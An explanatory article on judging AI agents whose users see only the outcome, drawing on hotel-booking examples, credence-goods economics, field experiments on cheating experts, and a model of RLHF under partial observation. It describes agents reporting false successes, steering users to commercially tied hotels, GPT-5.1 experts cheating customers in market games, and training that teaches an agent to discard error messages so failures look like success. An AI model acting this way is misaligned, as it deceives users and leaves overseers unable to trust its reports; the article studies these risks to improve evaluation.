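# Judging whether an AI agent served its user when the user sees only the result

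## What a user sees and does not see when an agent does the work

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task for a person by taking a series of actions, such as searching websites, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each reply, an agent may finish the whole task before it returns with a confirmation or a short report. The user then has to judge whether the work was good from that report and anything they learn afterwards.

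Definitions of an agent vary. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define one as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some autonomy, and acts towards goals that its user has set. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the system does before a person is next involved. Autonomy is lowest when the user approves every step and highest when the agent does the whole task and then reports the result. The same software can work either way, depending on how it is set up.

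Delegating a task means handing it over along with the authority to carry it out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish this from splitting a job into parts, because delegation also assigns responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. In law and economics, the person who hands over the task is called the principal, and the one who takes it on is called the agent. A principal–agent problem arises when the agent's motives differ from the principal's, so that the agent may withhold information or put its own aims first. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but a badly specified training objective can also lead a system to depart from what its user intended.

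In American law, a human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, owes the principal loyalty, care, obedience to lawful instructions and disclosure of the facts that matter. These duties let people trust an agent they cannot watch. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, and in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that it cannot fulfil the duties either, partly because so many parties shape its behaviour: the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user. Yet they write that "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means," which is also how people divide work with a human agent.

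In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority describes a shift for consumers "from using tools to delegating outcomes". A *delegated outcome* is the state of the world after an agent has acted for a user, whether or not the user sees it. It usually includes more than what the user asked for, as a hotel booking shows.

### One hotel booking, from request to confirmation email

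A traveller going to a conference in Lyon asks her agent to book a hotel near the conference centre for the nights of 9 and 10 March, for less than €150 a night. The agent has her card details, access to her email account and permission to buy without asking. A few minutes later, it tells her that she has a room at €139 a night, six minutes' walk from the centre, in a hotel with good reviews. A confirmation email is in her inbox.

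The agent first queried one or more booking sites, received a list of hotels and ranked them. The traveller doesn't know which sites it left out or how it ranked the hotels. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes a hypothetical travel agent that reserves an expensive hotel with commercial ties to the company behind the agent, and never mentions cheaper hotels with better reviews. Suppose the same happened here. A hotel with better reviews, twelve minutes from the conference centre, had a similar room for €112 that the traveller would have preferred. That room is a *missed alternative*, a better option available to the agent that the user never learns of.

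Next, the agent passed on her details. A hotel needs a name, an email address, the number of guests and a means of payment, but software with access to someone's messages and calendar could send much more. How much it sends depends on the product. Google began a full launch of hotel booking inside its AI search in August 2026. James Byers, who manages the product, told the travel-industry news site PhocusWire that hotels and booking sites receive only the data relevant to the booking, without the traveller's earlier searches or the rest of the conversation. Users do not see what data is sent, so they have to take Google's word for this.

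Somebody also had to accept the hotel's terms. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for hotels says that its booking system displays the terms and requires the customer to accept them before the booking goes through. An agent with wide permissions can accept them itself, and Genasci Smith and colleagues single out agreeing to a website's terms as a step that an agent may take without pausing. If the traveller had asked for a room she could cancel, and the agent accepted a non-refundable rate, she would find out only when she tried to cancel. If she never tried, the mistake would remain a *silent error*, one that produces no signal the user would ordinarily notice.

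Prices can change during this process. Expedia Group's *Common error responses*, a manual for developers who connect their software to the company's booking system, gives an example in which the software offers 100 when the current price is 120. The system rejects the request, and the software has to fetch the new price before it tries again. A user booking for herself would see the new price and decide whether to go on, but an agent may make that decision for her.

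The next step is the booking request, and the reply to it can be misleading. Expedia Group warns that an error message or a time-out does not prove that the booking failed, because the fault may have occurred after the system created the reservation. Most bookings settle within 13 to 30 seconds, but some take up to five minutes, and developers should expect as many as 5–6% of booking calls to end in a server error. The remedy is to look up the reservation afterwards to check whether it exists.

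An agent that skips the lookup may tell the traveller that she has a room when she has none. This is a *false success*, an agent's claim that a task is done when the recorded state of the system shows that it is not. The agent may instead mistake a time-out for a refusal, send a second request under a new reference number, and leave her paying for two rooms. The reservation record is the *ground truth* here, an independent record of what happened that anyone with access can use to check a claim.

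Even a valid booking is recorded in more than one system. Under Expedia Group's *Booking Retrieval and Booking Confirmation APIs*, the hotel retrieves the reservation from the platform and sends back its own confirmation number. According to Expedia Group's *Lodging Booking API*, the confirmation email goes to whatever address the software supplied with the request. An email in the traveller's inbox is therefore good evidence that the platform has a booking, and somewhat weaker evidence that the hotel has entered it in its own system.

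The traveller sees a message, a price and a confirmation. She does not see the hotels the agent passed over, the details it sent and to whom, the terms it accepted, or the hotel's own record. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents after the fact, points out that a user can verify an agent's summary only by returning to what the agent did. This is hard because a link to the search page may open without the filters and sort order the agent used, and a full log of its clicks, retries and dead ends can overwhelm an ordinary reader.

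Some services leave less to the software. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the traveller gets a list of hotels with reviews, picks one, chooses the room type, reviews the cancellation policy and pays. She can therefore see the terms and several rival hotels before she commits, but Google still determines which hotels are on the list and in what order. Byers told PhocusWire that hotels cannot pay for a higher place, though he did not rule out advertisements later.

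### Four questions about the result

"Did it work?" combines four questions that need different evidence and can have different answers for the same task. The table lists them for the hotel booking, an email that an agent sends in its user's name, and a contract that it summarizes.

| | Hotel booking | Email | Summary of a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do the task? | Does the hotel have a reservation in her name? | Did the message reach the recipient? | Does the summary rest on the whole contract, or only on its opening pages? |
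| Did it do the task as asked? | Is the room in Lyon, near the centre, for the right nights and under €150? | Did it go to the right person, with the right attachment and the points she listed? | Does it cover the topics she named, correctly and at the length she wanted? |
| Was this the best available choice for this user? | Did another hotel suit her better? | Would a milder wording, or a day's delay, have served her better? | Did it leave out a clause that mattered more to her than those it included? |
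| Did the agent use means she would accept? | What data did it share, and what did it agree to? | Did it search private messages for material, or promise something on her behalf? | Did it upload a confidential document to another company's service? |

A reservation can be real but for the wrong month. It can also match the request fully and still be a worse choice than the €112 room. Even if the agent booked the €112 room, it could have done so in a way the traveller would reject, such as claiming a corporate discount she isn't entitled to. She would be pleased with the price and not learn about the discount until the receptionist asked for her company card.

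A better option counts as available, and so counts against the agent, only if the agent could have found it at the time and had the authority to take it. A better room that comes free the next morning, when another guest cancels, does not count against the agent.

Timing matters more for the email than for the hotel booking, which the traveller can often still cancel. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email, like executing a financial trade, as irreversible, whereas a draft is easy to change. By the time the user learns that the tone was wrong, the recipient has read the email. She may never learn it, because people who are offended by a message often don't reply.

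The summary poses a different difficulty because she asked for it to avoid reading the contract. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes an agent that passes part of a contract review to a second agent, asking for a summary of the indemnification clauses, which set out who must cover whose losses. The second agent returns a clean, well-organized summary with no error message or delay, but the summary is wrong because that agent runs on a cheaper model that does not reliably track which party indemnifies which.

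Quizzing the agent about the document offers limited protection. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of financial documents, distinguishes between the information a system can retrieve from a document and the information that affects its judgment. A system may give the right figure when asked for a company's debt, but that does not show that its recommendation took the debt into account.

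### The request, the rating and the user's interest

Each of the four questions assumes a standard of success, and three possible standards are easy to confuse. The *literal request* is what the user's words ask for. *Reported satisfaction* is what the user says or signals about the work, such as a rating, a survey answer or a lack of complaint. The *user's interest* is what the user would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This depends on the user's own preferences, so if the traveller would gladly pay another €50 for a view of the river, the view is part of her interest, even if a thriftier person might advise against it.

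In a variation on the Lyon request, what the traveller asks for, what she rates highly and what she would choose with full information are three different rooms. She asks for the cheapest hotel within ten minutes' walk of the conference centre. The room that fits her words costs €98 but is opposite a building site where the crew works through the night. The agent instead books a €139 room and tells her that the hotel has cut the price from €199. She is delighted and gives it five stars, unaware that the hotel hardly ever charges €199. If she knew all this, she would choose a quiet room at €112, two minutes beyond her limit. An evaluator who relied on either her words or her rating would therefore approve a room that would not be her informed choice.

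Reported satisfaction is by far the easiest of these to collect, and it is used to train models as well as to inform managers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate what a model produces, based only on what they know, and training then shifts the model towards the outputs or actions they prefer.

The user's interest is much harder to determine. The traveller cannot report it because she lacks the facts it depends on. An evaluator can tell her about the €112 room and ask again, or try to infer from her other choices what she would have said. Neither method is fully reliable. Someone who has just had a pleasant stay may not care about €27 a night that would have mattered to her a week before.

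### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by whether and when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are a *search good*, which the buyer can inspect before paying. Wine is an *experience good*, whose quality the buyer discovers by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

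*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "credence good". In the first, buyers can tell how well off they are afterwards but not whether they got what they needed. For example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new gearbox. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with food sold as organic.

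A hotel room is partly an experience good. On the evening of 9 March the traveller learns whether the receptionist can find her booking, and by morning she knows whether the bed was comfortable and the street quiet. If the agent reported a booking it never made, she finds out at check-in, when she needs the room. But the stay does not reveal that the €112 room was available. She may judge the room she slept in correctly and still not know that she should have been in another, like the driver with the new gearbox. Her personal data resembles the organic food in that she knows how she wants the agent to treat it, but nothing about the stay reveals whether it did.

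If she had made the booking herself, she could have compared prices and seen the cheaper room on the screen before she paid. Because she handed that comparison to the agent, she has to take it on trust. With the contract, trusting the agent saves her the effort of reading it, but the text stays the same and she can always read it later. The hotel search is harder to check because the results change. Expedia Group receives new rates several times a second, so a traveller who repeats the search a week later gets a different list, and unless someone saved the original, she can't compare the agent's choice with the other rooms it found.

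## Economic theory and field tests of experts whose work customers cannot judge

The traveller who can no longer compare her room in Lyon with the others is in much the same position as a driver collecting a car from a garage. Economists have studied the driver's problem for more than fifty years. They have worked out when a garage gains by cheating and measured how often real experts cheat in trades where customers rarely notice.

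Darby and Karni, who introduced the concept of the credence good in 1973, observed that diagnosis and repair usually go together, since a transmission is cheapest to fix while it is open for inspection. The mechanic who decides what the car needs therefore also sells the repair. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Darby and Karni argued that a garage with idle capacity is tempted to do needless repairs, while one with too many customers is tempted to bill for repairs it hasn't done. Later economists studied one temptation or the other and reached conflicting conclusions, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a single model to explain why.

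### A garage with two repairs and two prices

A car won't start. The fault is equally likely to be minor or major, and only the garage can find out which. A minor repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only a minor fault, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 to the driver. If the driver stays away, he and the garage each get 1.6 from doing something else. The garage posts its two prices in advance, and a driver who comes in accepts whatever repair it recommends. (These are the numbers that Dulleck and colleagues later used in their laboratory market.)

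The garage can cheat in three ways. *Undertreatment* is a minor repair for a major fault, *overtreatment* is a major repair for a minor fault, and *overcharging* is a minor repair with a bill for a major one. Only undertreatment leaves the driver with a car that doesn't run. After overtreatment, overcharging or honest service, he drives away satisfied.

Two things can protect the driver. *Liability* means the garage must fix the problem. *Verifiability* means the driver can see which repair he got, so the bill has to match the work. For example, the mechanic might hand over the old part. Suppose the garage posts prices of 6 and 8.

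| What the garage does | Its profit | Under verifiability | Under liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor repair, bill of 6 | 4 | Possible | Possible only for a minor fault |
| Minor repair, bill of 8 | 6 | Impossible | Possible only for a minor fault |
| Major repair, bill of 6 | 0 | Impossible | Possible |
| Major repair, bill of 8 | 2 | Possible | Possible |

With neither protection, the garage always does the minor repair and charges 8. The driver gets a working car half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so he expects to lose 3 and stays at home. At a price of 3 he would come, because he would expect to gain 2, more than the 1.6 he gets by staying at home. But the garage would then earn only 1 and would rather not open. They therefore give up a trade that would have created an average surplus of 6.

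Under liability, the garage gives every car the repair it needs. It still bills minor repairs as major ones, at 8, so half its bills are false. But it has no reason to do a major repair when a minor one would be enough, since the major repair costs it 4 more and the bill is 8 either way. A driver who expects to pay 8 for either repair still gains 2, which is enough to bring him in.

Under verifiability, the garage's choice of repair depends on its prices. If it charges 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, it earns more from minor repairs, so it does only those and half the cars still don't run. At 4 and 10 it earns more from major repairs, so it does only those. Every car then runs, but half the drivers unknowingly pay for work they didn't need. The garage gains nothing by lying only when both repairs are equally profitable, as at 6 and 10. Drivers who understand this will visit only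 garages with equal markups, so garages have a reason to post such prices.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either protection alone ensures that every customer gets the right treatment, if customers are alike and accept the recommended repair after a diagnosis. If second opinions are cheap, the flat price that emerges under liability cannot last. Some garages offer only minor repairs at a lower price, others are left with the major faults, and drivers pay for two diagnoses. If customers differ in how likely they are to have a major fault, a garage without competitors can sell honest diagnosis to the low-risk customers and sell everyone else a major repair without a real diagnosis.

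Travel agents are one of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's examples of roughly equal markups, because they earn a similar margin on every product or charge a fixed fee. The traveller's software agent would not be neutral in this way if the company behind it earned more from the €139 room than from the €112 one. She has verifiability because her confirmation shows which room she got, and a form of liability if the hotel must honour the booking, but neither reveals the alternative she missed. Equal markups would remove the agent's reason to hide that alternative, but the agent might still have searched badly, a possibility the model excludes by assuming that the expert always knows the right answer.

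Both protections are also weaker in practice than in theory. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, point out that a court can hardly establish whether a treatment cured a headache, and that a repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason. Verifiability can also fail, because the worn part a mechanic shows as proof may have come from another car.

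### What a principal should measure and watch

Equal markups work because they give the expert no reason to prefer one kind of work over another. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, reached a related conclusion about employees with several tasks. Suppose a worker can divide the day between two tasks and minds only the total number of hours. If an hour on the first task earns 5 and an hour on the second earns 3, he gains 2 for every hour he moves to the first, so he spends the whole day on it. He will work on both only if an extra hour pays the same on each.

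If an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, it cannot reward the other, and a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. An employer who cares enough about the unmeasured task may do better to pay a fixed wage, as long as the worker will make a reasonable effort without a bonus. Developers paid by how many bookings their agent completes have the same reason to neglect how widely it searches.

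Watching an expert's work as well as its result can backfire. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat analysed an expert who wants to appear able and whose employer may see the expert's actions, their consequences, or both. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose 200 technicians each examine one machine. Half are able and half are weak, but none knows which he is. Seven in ten machines have a common fault and the rest have a rare one. The able technicians always find the right fault, while the weak ones are right only half the time. If they all report what their tests indicate, 120 diagnose the common fault, of whom 70 are able, and 80 diagnose the rare fault, of whom 30 are able.

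An employer who sees only the diagnosis has reason to think better of a technician who reports the common fault, because 58% of the technicians who report it are able, compared with 38% of those who report the rare one. A technician whose test points to the rare fault can protect his reputation by reporting the common one, even though the test is right in 45 of the 80 cases where it points to the rare fault. If the employer sees only whether the machine works afterwards, the technician does best to follow his test.

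Prat calls the first kind of behaviour conformist. It harms the employer by leading to worse decisions and by making able experts harder to tell from weak ones. The problem can be removed if the employer sees both the expert's action and its consequence. In the example, an employer who later learned which fault the machine had would no longer reward an expert for wrongly diagnosing the common one. A user who reads an agent's steps but cannot judge the outcome is like the employer who sees only the diagnosis.

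### The garage game with 936 students

Theory treats liability and verifiability as equally good. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 students, who earned €14 each on average. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played the garage game for 16 rounds. The experimenters varied whether there was liability, whether there was verifiability, whether buyers could recognize a seller from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose among sellers. The table gives the results for the simplest market, in which each buyer met one anonymous seller at a time.

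| | Neither protection | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade predicted by theory | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Trade observed | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overcharging for minor treatment | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |

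Liability worked about as well as predicted, and verifiability made almost no difference. This is partly because sellers posted equal markups in only about 4% of cases. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which split the gains evenly if the seller is honest but make the minor treatment more profitable. Buyers did not punish this, though the theory assumes they would. Even at equal markups, sellers overtreated 40% of the buyers with minor problems. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that some people are spiteful or dislike earning less than the customer, and so choose the wrong treatment when honesty would cost them nothing. In a follow-up experiment with 128 people, fewer than a quarter behaved like the purely selfish sellers the theory assumes. Others were generous, which would explain why the market with no protection did better than predicted.

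Buyers were slow to learn. Without liability, they earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out, yet around half kept buying. After a round of undertreatment, 32% bought again in the next round, compared with 57% after a satisfactory one. A buyer with a minor problem cannot be undertreated, so a string of good results might mean the seller was honest or the buyer was just lucky.

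Reputation and competition, which people usually rely on to discipline sellers, did little here. When buyers could recognize sellers and neither protection applied, overcharging fell from 88% to 62% and trade rose to 63%, but the gains from trade did not rise significantly. Competition cut the average price of the major treatment from 7.3 to 5.7 and brought in more buyers, but it also raised undertreatment from 53% to 73%, which cancelled the benefit.

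Kerschbamer and Sutter report a repeat of the experiment with 96 car mechanics instead of students as sellers. As in the original experiment, liability raised efficiency but verifiability did not. The mechanics overtreated more often than the students at first, but the difference faded over the rounds.

### Taxi rides with a hidden GPS logger

Laboratory experiments can show which rules matter, but not how often professionals cheat at work. To measure that, researchers have to pose as customers while knowing something ordinary customers don't.

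*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field test in Athens. Three men in their late twenties took taxis from the same rank to the same destination, one or two minutes apart, each carrying a hidden GPS logger. The first gave the address in Greek and said nothing more. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he did not know the city. The third said the same in English. Fares follow one national tariff, so a Greek visitor would probably know how drivers calculate the fare even if he did not know the route. A foreigner might know neither.

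The GPS track distinguishes two kinds of cheating. Comparing the three routes reveals detours, a form of overtreatment, and comparing the fare charged with the correct fare for the route driven reveals overcharging. According to the 2011 working paper on the experiment, drivers had a financial incentive to cheat because they owned their taxis or rented them for a fixed sum, so they kept all of any extra fare. The researchers estimated that a minute on a detour earned drivers more than twice as much as a minute in a traffic jam.

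According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers on 348 rides took both kinds of stranger on longer detours than the apparent local. The detours cost passengers less than €1 on average. Overcharging added about €3 when it happened, and it happened to 23% of the foreigners and 6% of the Greek speakers. Drivers may have cheated foreigners for being foreign rather than for being uninformed, and the experimenters could not rule this out. Still, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare, although they would almost certainly never meet the driver again.

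The working paper, based on the first 174 rides, had also reported that passengers in suits fared worse than those in casual clothes. In the published version, which covered twice as many rides, perceived income had no apparent effect.

In a second Athens experiment, *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter studied how drivers behave when they expect a passenger not to care about the cost. Riley (2017) reports in *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* that drivers in the 400 rides were much more likely to overcharge when they knew someone else was paying.

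### Computers with a planted fault

A taxi ride is easy to check because anyone with a map can find a sensible route. To check a repair, the tester has to know what was wrong, and the surest way to know is to cause the fault.

For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots. This makes a laptop beep and show a black screen. Pushing the modules back in fixes the problem without new parts, and 28 of 30 repair shops told the researchers it was easy or very easy to diagnose. The people who delivered the laptops did not know the purpose of the study.

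In the basic version, 24 German shops received a laptop with no hint about the cause of the fault. They charged €38 on average, with bills ranging from nothing to €96. The average diagnosis fee was about €36 among the shops that published one, and 42% of the 24 shops charged more than that. The researchers take this as a sign of mistreatment, but the measure is rough because an honest shop might have a higher fee.

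Comparing the versions gives stronger evidence, because the laptops were the same and only the customer's message changed. When customers passed on a wrong guess from the internet, that the main board might be faulty, the average bill rose to €67, or €85 with one extreme bill of €450 included. A correct guess did not lower the price. When customers instead set a price limit of €200, the average bill rose to €87. Shops that received the wrong guess or the price limit were also about three times as likely to claim an unrelated repair.

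Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes an earlier experiment in Austria, in which undercover customers took computers with the same defective memory to 61 shops and half of them mentioned insurance. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it, mainly because shops billed for needless parts and overstated their working time.

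Other testers have used healthy customers instead of broken machines. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss study in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. This result depends on the judgment that his teeth were sound, and an over-cautious dentist would look the same as a dishonest one. This is less of a problem in the laptop study, since hardly any competent technician could mistake a loose module for a faulty main board.

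### Why ratings cannot replace a planted fault

A customer who pays €96 to have a loose module pushed back in has a working laptop and no reason to complain. He is in the same position as the overtreated or overcharged driver in the model, and his five-star review is sincere. Even a large number of such reviews cannot show what share of a shop's customers needed the work they paid for. Experimenters who plant a fault know which repair the laptop needs, while reviewers do not.

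Ratings can still help customers find fairer shops, though. In a second round of the experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the laptops to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43 on average for the same repair, and the others charged €60. Reviewers mostly rated friendliness and whether the repair had worked, so shops that did well on what customers could see also tended to charge more fairly, which customers could not judge. This link may not hold outside Berlin repair shops. It also reversed among the reviews that Yelp's software did not recommend as reliable, where positive reviews went with higher prices. Nobody could have learned from the reviews alone which ones to trust, because the researchers needed the planted fault to find out which shops were overcharging.

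### Identical stock orders with several brokers

A tester cannot always plant a problem with a known answer. No one knows in advance the best price for a share at 10:31 tomorrow, just as no one could tell the traveller what the best room in Lyon would cost. In such cases, the tester can instead give the same order to several experts at the same moment and compare what they deliver.

For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues opened six accounts at five American brokers and placed 85,000 simultaneous market orders (instructions to buy or sell immediately at the going price). The average cost of buying a share and selling it again, excluding commission, ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% across the accounts. That is about $6 to $37 on an $8,000 trade, the average retail size according to WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing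 of stock trades* (2022).

An investor with one account would see only a completed order at a plausible price. Comparing it with a second order placed a minute later would not help, because the market would have moved. Placing the orders at the same time avoids this problem, and would also avoid it for a hotel search whose results change several times a second.

Brokers send many orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill them away from the stock exchange, and some brokers take payment for doing so. Using the parallel orders, Schwarz and colleagues found that these payments, though the most obvious explanation, did not account for the price differences between brokers. The wholesalers were systematically giving different brokers different prices for the same trade, so judging brokers by this visible conflict of interest would not have shown which ones got better prices.

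Professional intermediaries do not necessarily correct differences in cost between the providers they use. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) used 150,000 actual trades and found large, lasting differences in cost between the wholesalers that a single broker used. Many brokers hardly changed where they sent their orders, and some consistently sent more to the expensive wholesalers.

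A parallel order can show that one broker did worse than another, but not how good the best price could have been. If all five brokers had missed the same opportunity, the comparison would not have revealed it. A planted fault gives an absolute standard, but only for the kinds of problems testers know how to plant. Both methods work only if the expert does not recognize the test, and the same concern applies when developers give planted tasks to AI agents.

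### Language models as experts and customers

Two recent studies had language models play the garage game. Both used the numbers given above, with four experts competing for four customers, but an expert without customers earned nothing instead of 1.6. This makes a price of 3 worth accepting for experts. With no protection, theory predicts that customers will buy at 3 and that experts will undertreat every major problem.

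Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran single-round markets with human players, language models, or both. Without liability, no exchange between a model expert and a model customer succeeded. The experts consistently intended to cheat, and the customers stayed away. Human-only markets generally did better, because some human experts were honest and customers were more willing to trust them.

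Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. The two most popular choices were pure self-interest and the greatest total benefit for expert and customer together. When customers could see the choice, experts whose models had objectives that took the customer's interests into account displaced the self-interested models and the humans who decided for themselves, and the markets became very efficient even without liability. These gains disappeared when customers could not see the choice. The result is promising, but the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one. In an ordinary market customers would have to trust the disclosure, so the objective itself would be something like a credence good.

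In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both the experts and the customers, in 50 single-round markets and 15 sixteen-round markets for each set of conditions. The single-round markets again mostly failed without liability. Over sixteen rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market, but the experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about the customer's earnings. Customers looked at how low prices were and ignored the markups, which are the game's only clue to the expert's incentives. Verifiability did no better than no protection, much as with the students. Reputation had a small and inconsistent effect.

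A few sentences in the prompt had a large effect on how honest the experts were. Experts told to dislike unequal earnings almost never undertreated anyone, though they overtreated more. Experts told to maximize total benefit were honest but set ruinously low prices. The rate of cheating in these markets is therefore not a fixed trait of GPT-5.1, let alone of later models.

In the human experiments, the direction of the effects has carried over fairly well from the laboratory to real experts, but the rates have not. Mechanics responded to liability as students did, and Athens taxi drivers cheated more when passengers knew less, as theory predicts. Sellers in the laboratory overcharged in 62% to 88% of the cases where they could, depending on the market, whereas the taxi drivers overcharged 23% of foreigners, and a German study of 134 garages that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe found a rate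 of 4.5%. Real experts may worry about their licence or their conscience, and their customers are not given a table of costs and probabilities.

The gap could be wider for language models, and its direction is hard to guess. GPT-5.1 played as "Player A" or "Player B" in a game with stated payoffs, whereas a booking agent typically works under instructions to help its user and has no earnings of its own. Whatever incentives it has come from its training and the company that deploys it. The simulations can show that a market rule fails even in simple conditions, as verifiability did. To estimate how often a deployed agent picks the €139 room, researchers would need something closer to the Athens method, with many ordinary-looking requests and a record of what else was available.

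## A mathematical model of feedback from people who see only part of the work

A customer who doesn't know that a laptop repair was overpriced may sincerely give it five stars, which can mislead the next customer. If a company trains an AI agent on such ratings, the ratings also change how the agent works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program infers what people value from their choices between pieces of work, and training then favours work that scores well on those values. Earlier mathematical analyses assumed that these people see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when they see only part of it.

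### What the feedback teaches

Suppose an agent installs software on a computer and an evaluator judges the work from the log file alone. The *history* is everything that happened, step by step. Each history has a true value, which is the value the evaluator would give it if she knew all of it. But different histories can leave the same log, so she judges the log by the average value of the histories that could have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

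The program that learns from her choices has the full history and is built on the false assumption that she saw it too. If an installation fails but the log leads her to believe that the agent sensibly decided not to try it, the program assigns the failure the value of that sensible decision.

In symbols:

- G(s) is the *true return*, the sum of the rewards for each state in history s.
- O(s) is the observation that history s produces, such as a log.
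- B(s′ | o) is the evaluator's *belief*, the probability she gives to history s′ on seeing observation o.
- G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all histories s′, is how good history s looks to her.

The model allows her choices to be somewhat inconsistent. If one log looks better to her than another by an amount d, she prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how consistent she is. With β and d both at 1, she picks the better-looking log 73% of the time. Each probability corresponds to exactly one value of d, so with enough comparisons the program can calculate every difference in value. Because she sees only logs, the program recovers G_obs. It would recover G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, if she saw whole histories.

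An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Let J be the average of G over the histories a policy produces, and J_obs the average of G_obs. The evaluator wants the policy with the highest J, but training selects the one with the highest J_obs. The agent need not intend to mislead for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever looks good.

### A failed installation that leaves no message

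In the first worked example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics chip. The driver is worth 1 and a working CUDA installation adds 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is the extra harm of not telling the user. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent adds that instruction.

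If the log shows the driver and nothing more, the agent either stopped there, which is worth 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −4 − r. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r) to her. A log with an error message is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore pays as long as 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means as long as

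h < 5/(5 + r).

When the extra harm, r, is 1, hiding benefits the agent unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence conceals a failure. That threshold falls to 50% when r is 5 and to 20% when r is 20. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect these thresholds, because success looks the same with or without the instruction. The table gives the average values when that chance is 50% and r is 1.

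| After installing the driver | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and keep error messages | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard error messages | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure still trains the agent to hide failures. Lang and colleagues simulated the training at different levels of suspicion and harm, and the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

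They measure such misjudgements with two quantities. The *overestimation error* of a history is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. At 50% suspicion, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks worth −2, an overestimate of 3. Hidden failures happen in half of all attempts, so the policy's average overestimation error is 1.5. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher. The reference here is the truly best policy.

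### An evaluator who suspects too much

A second example shows that suspicion also has a downside. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary installer logs only errors, so an empty log means either that NumPy was installed or that the agent never tried. With a "verbose" option, the log confirms a successful installation but fills with text the evaluator would rather not see. Lang and colleagues' formulas imply that NumPy is worth 5, that a failed attempt subtracts 1, and that the long log subtracts r from the value of a success.

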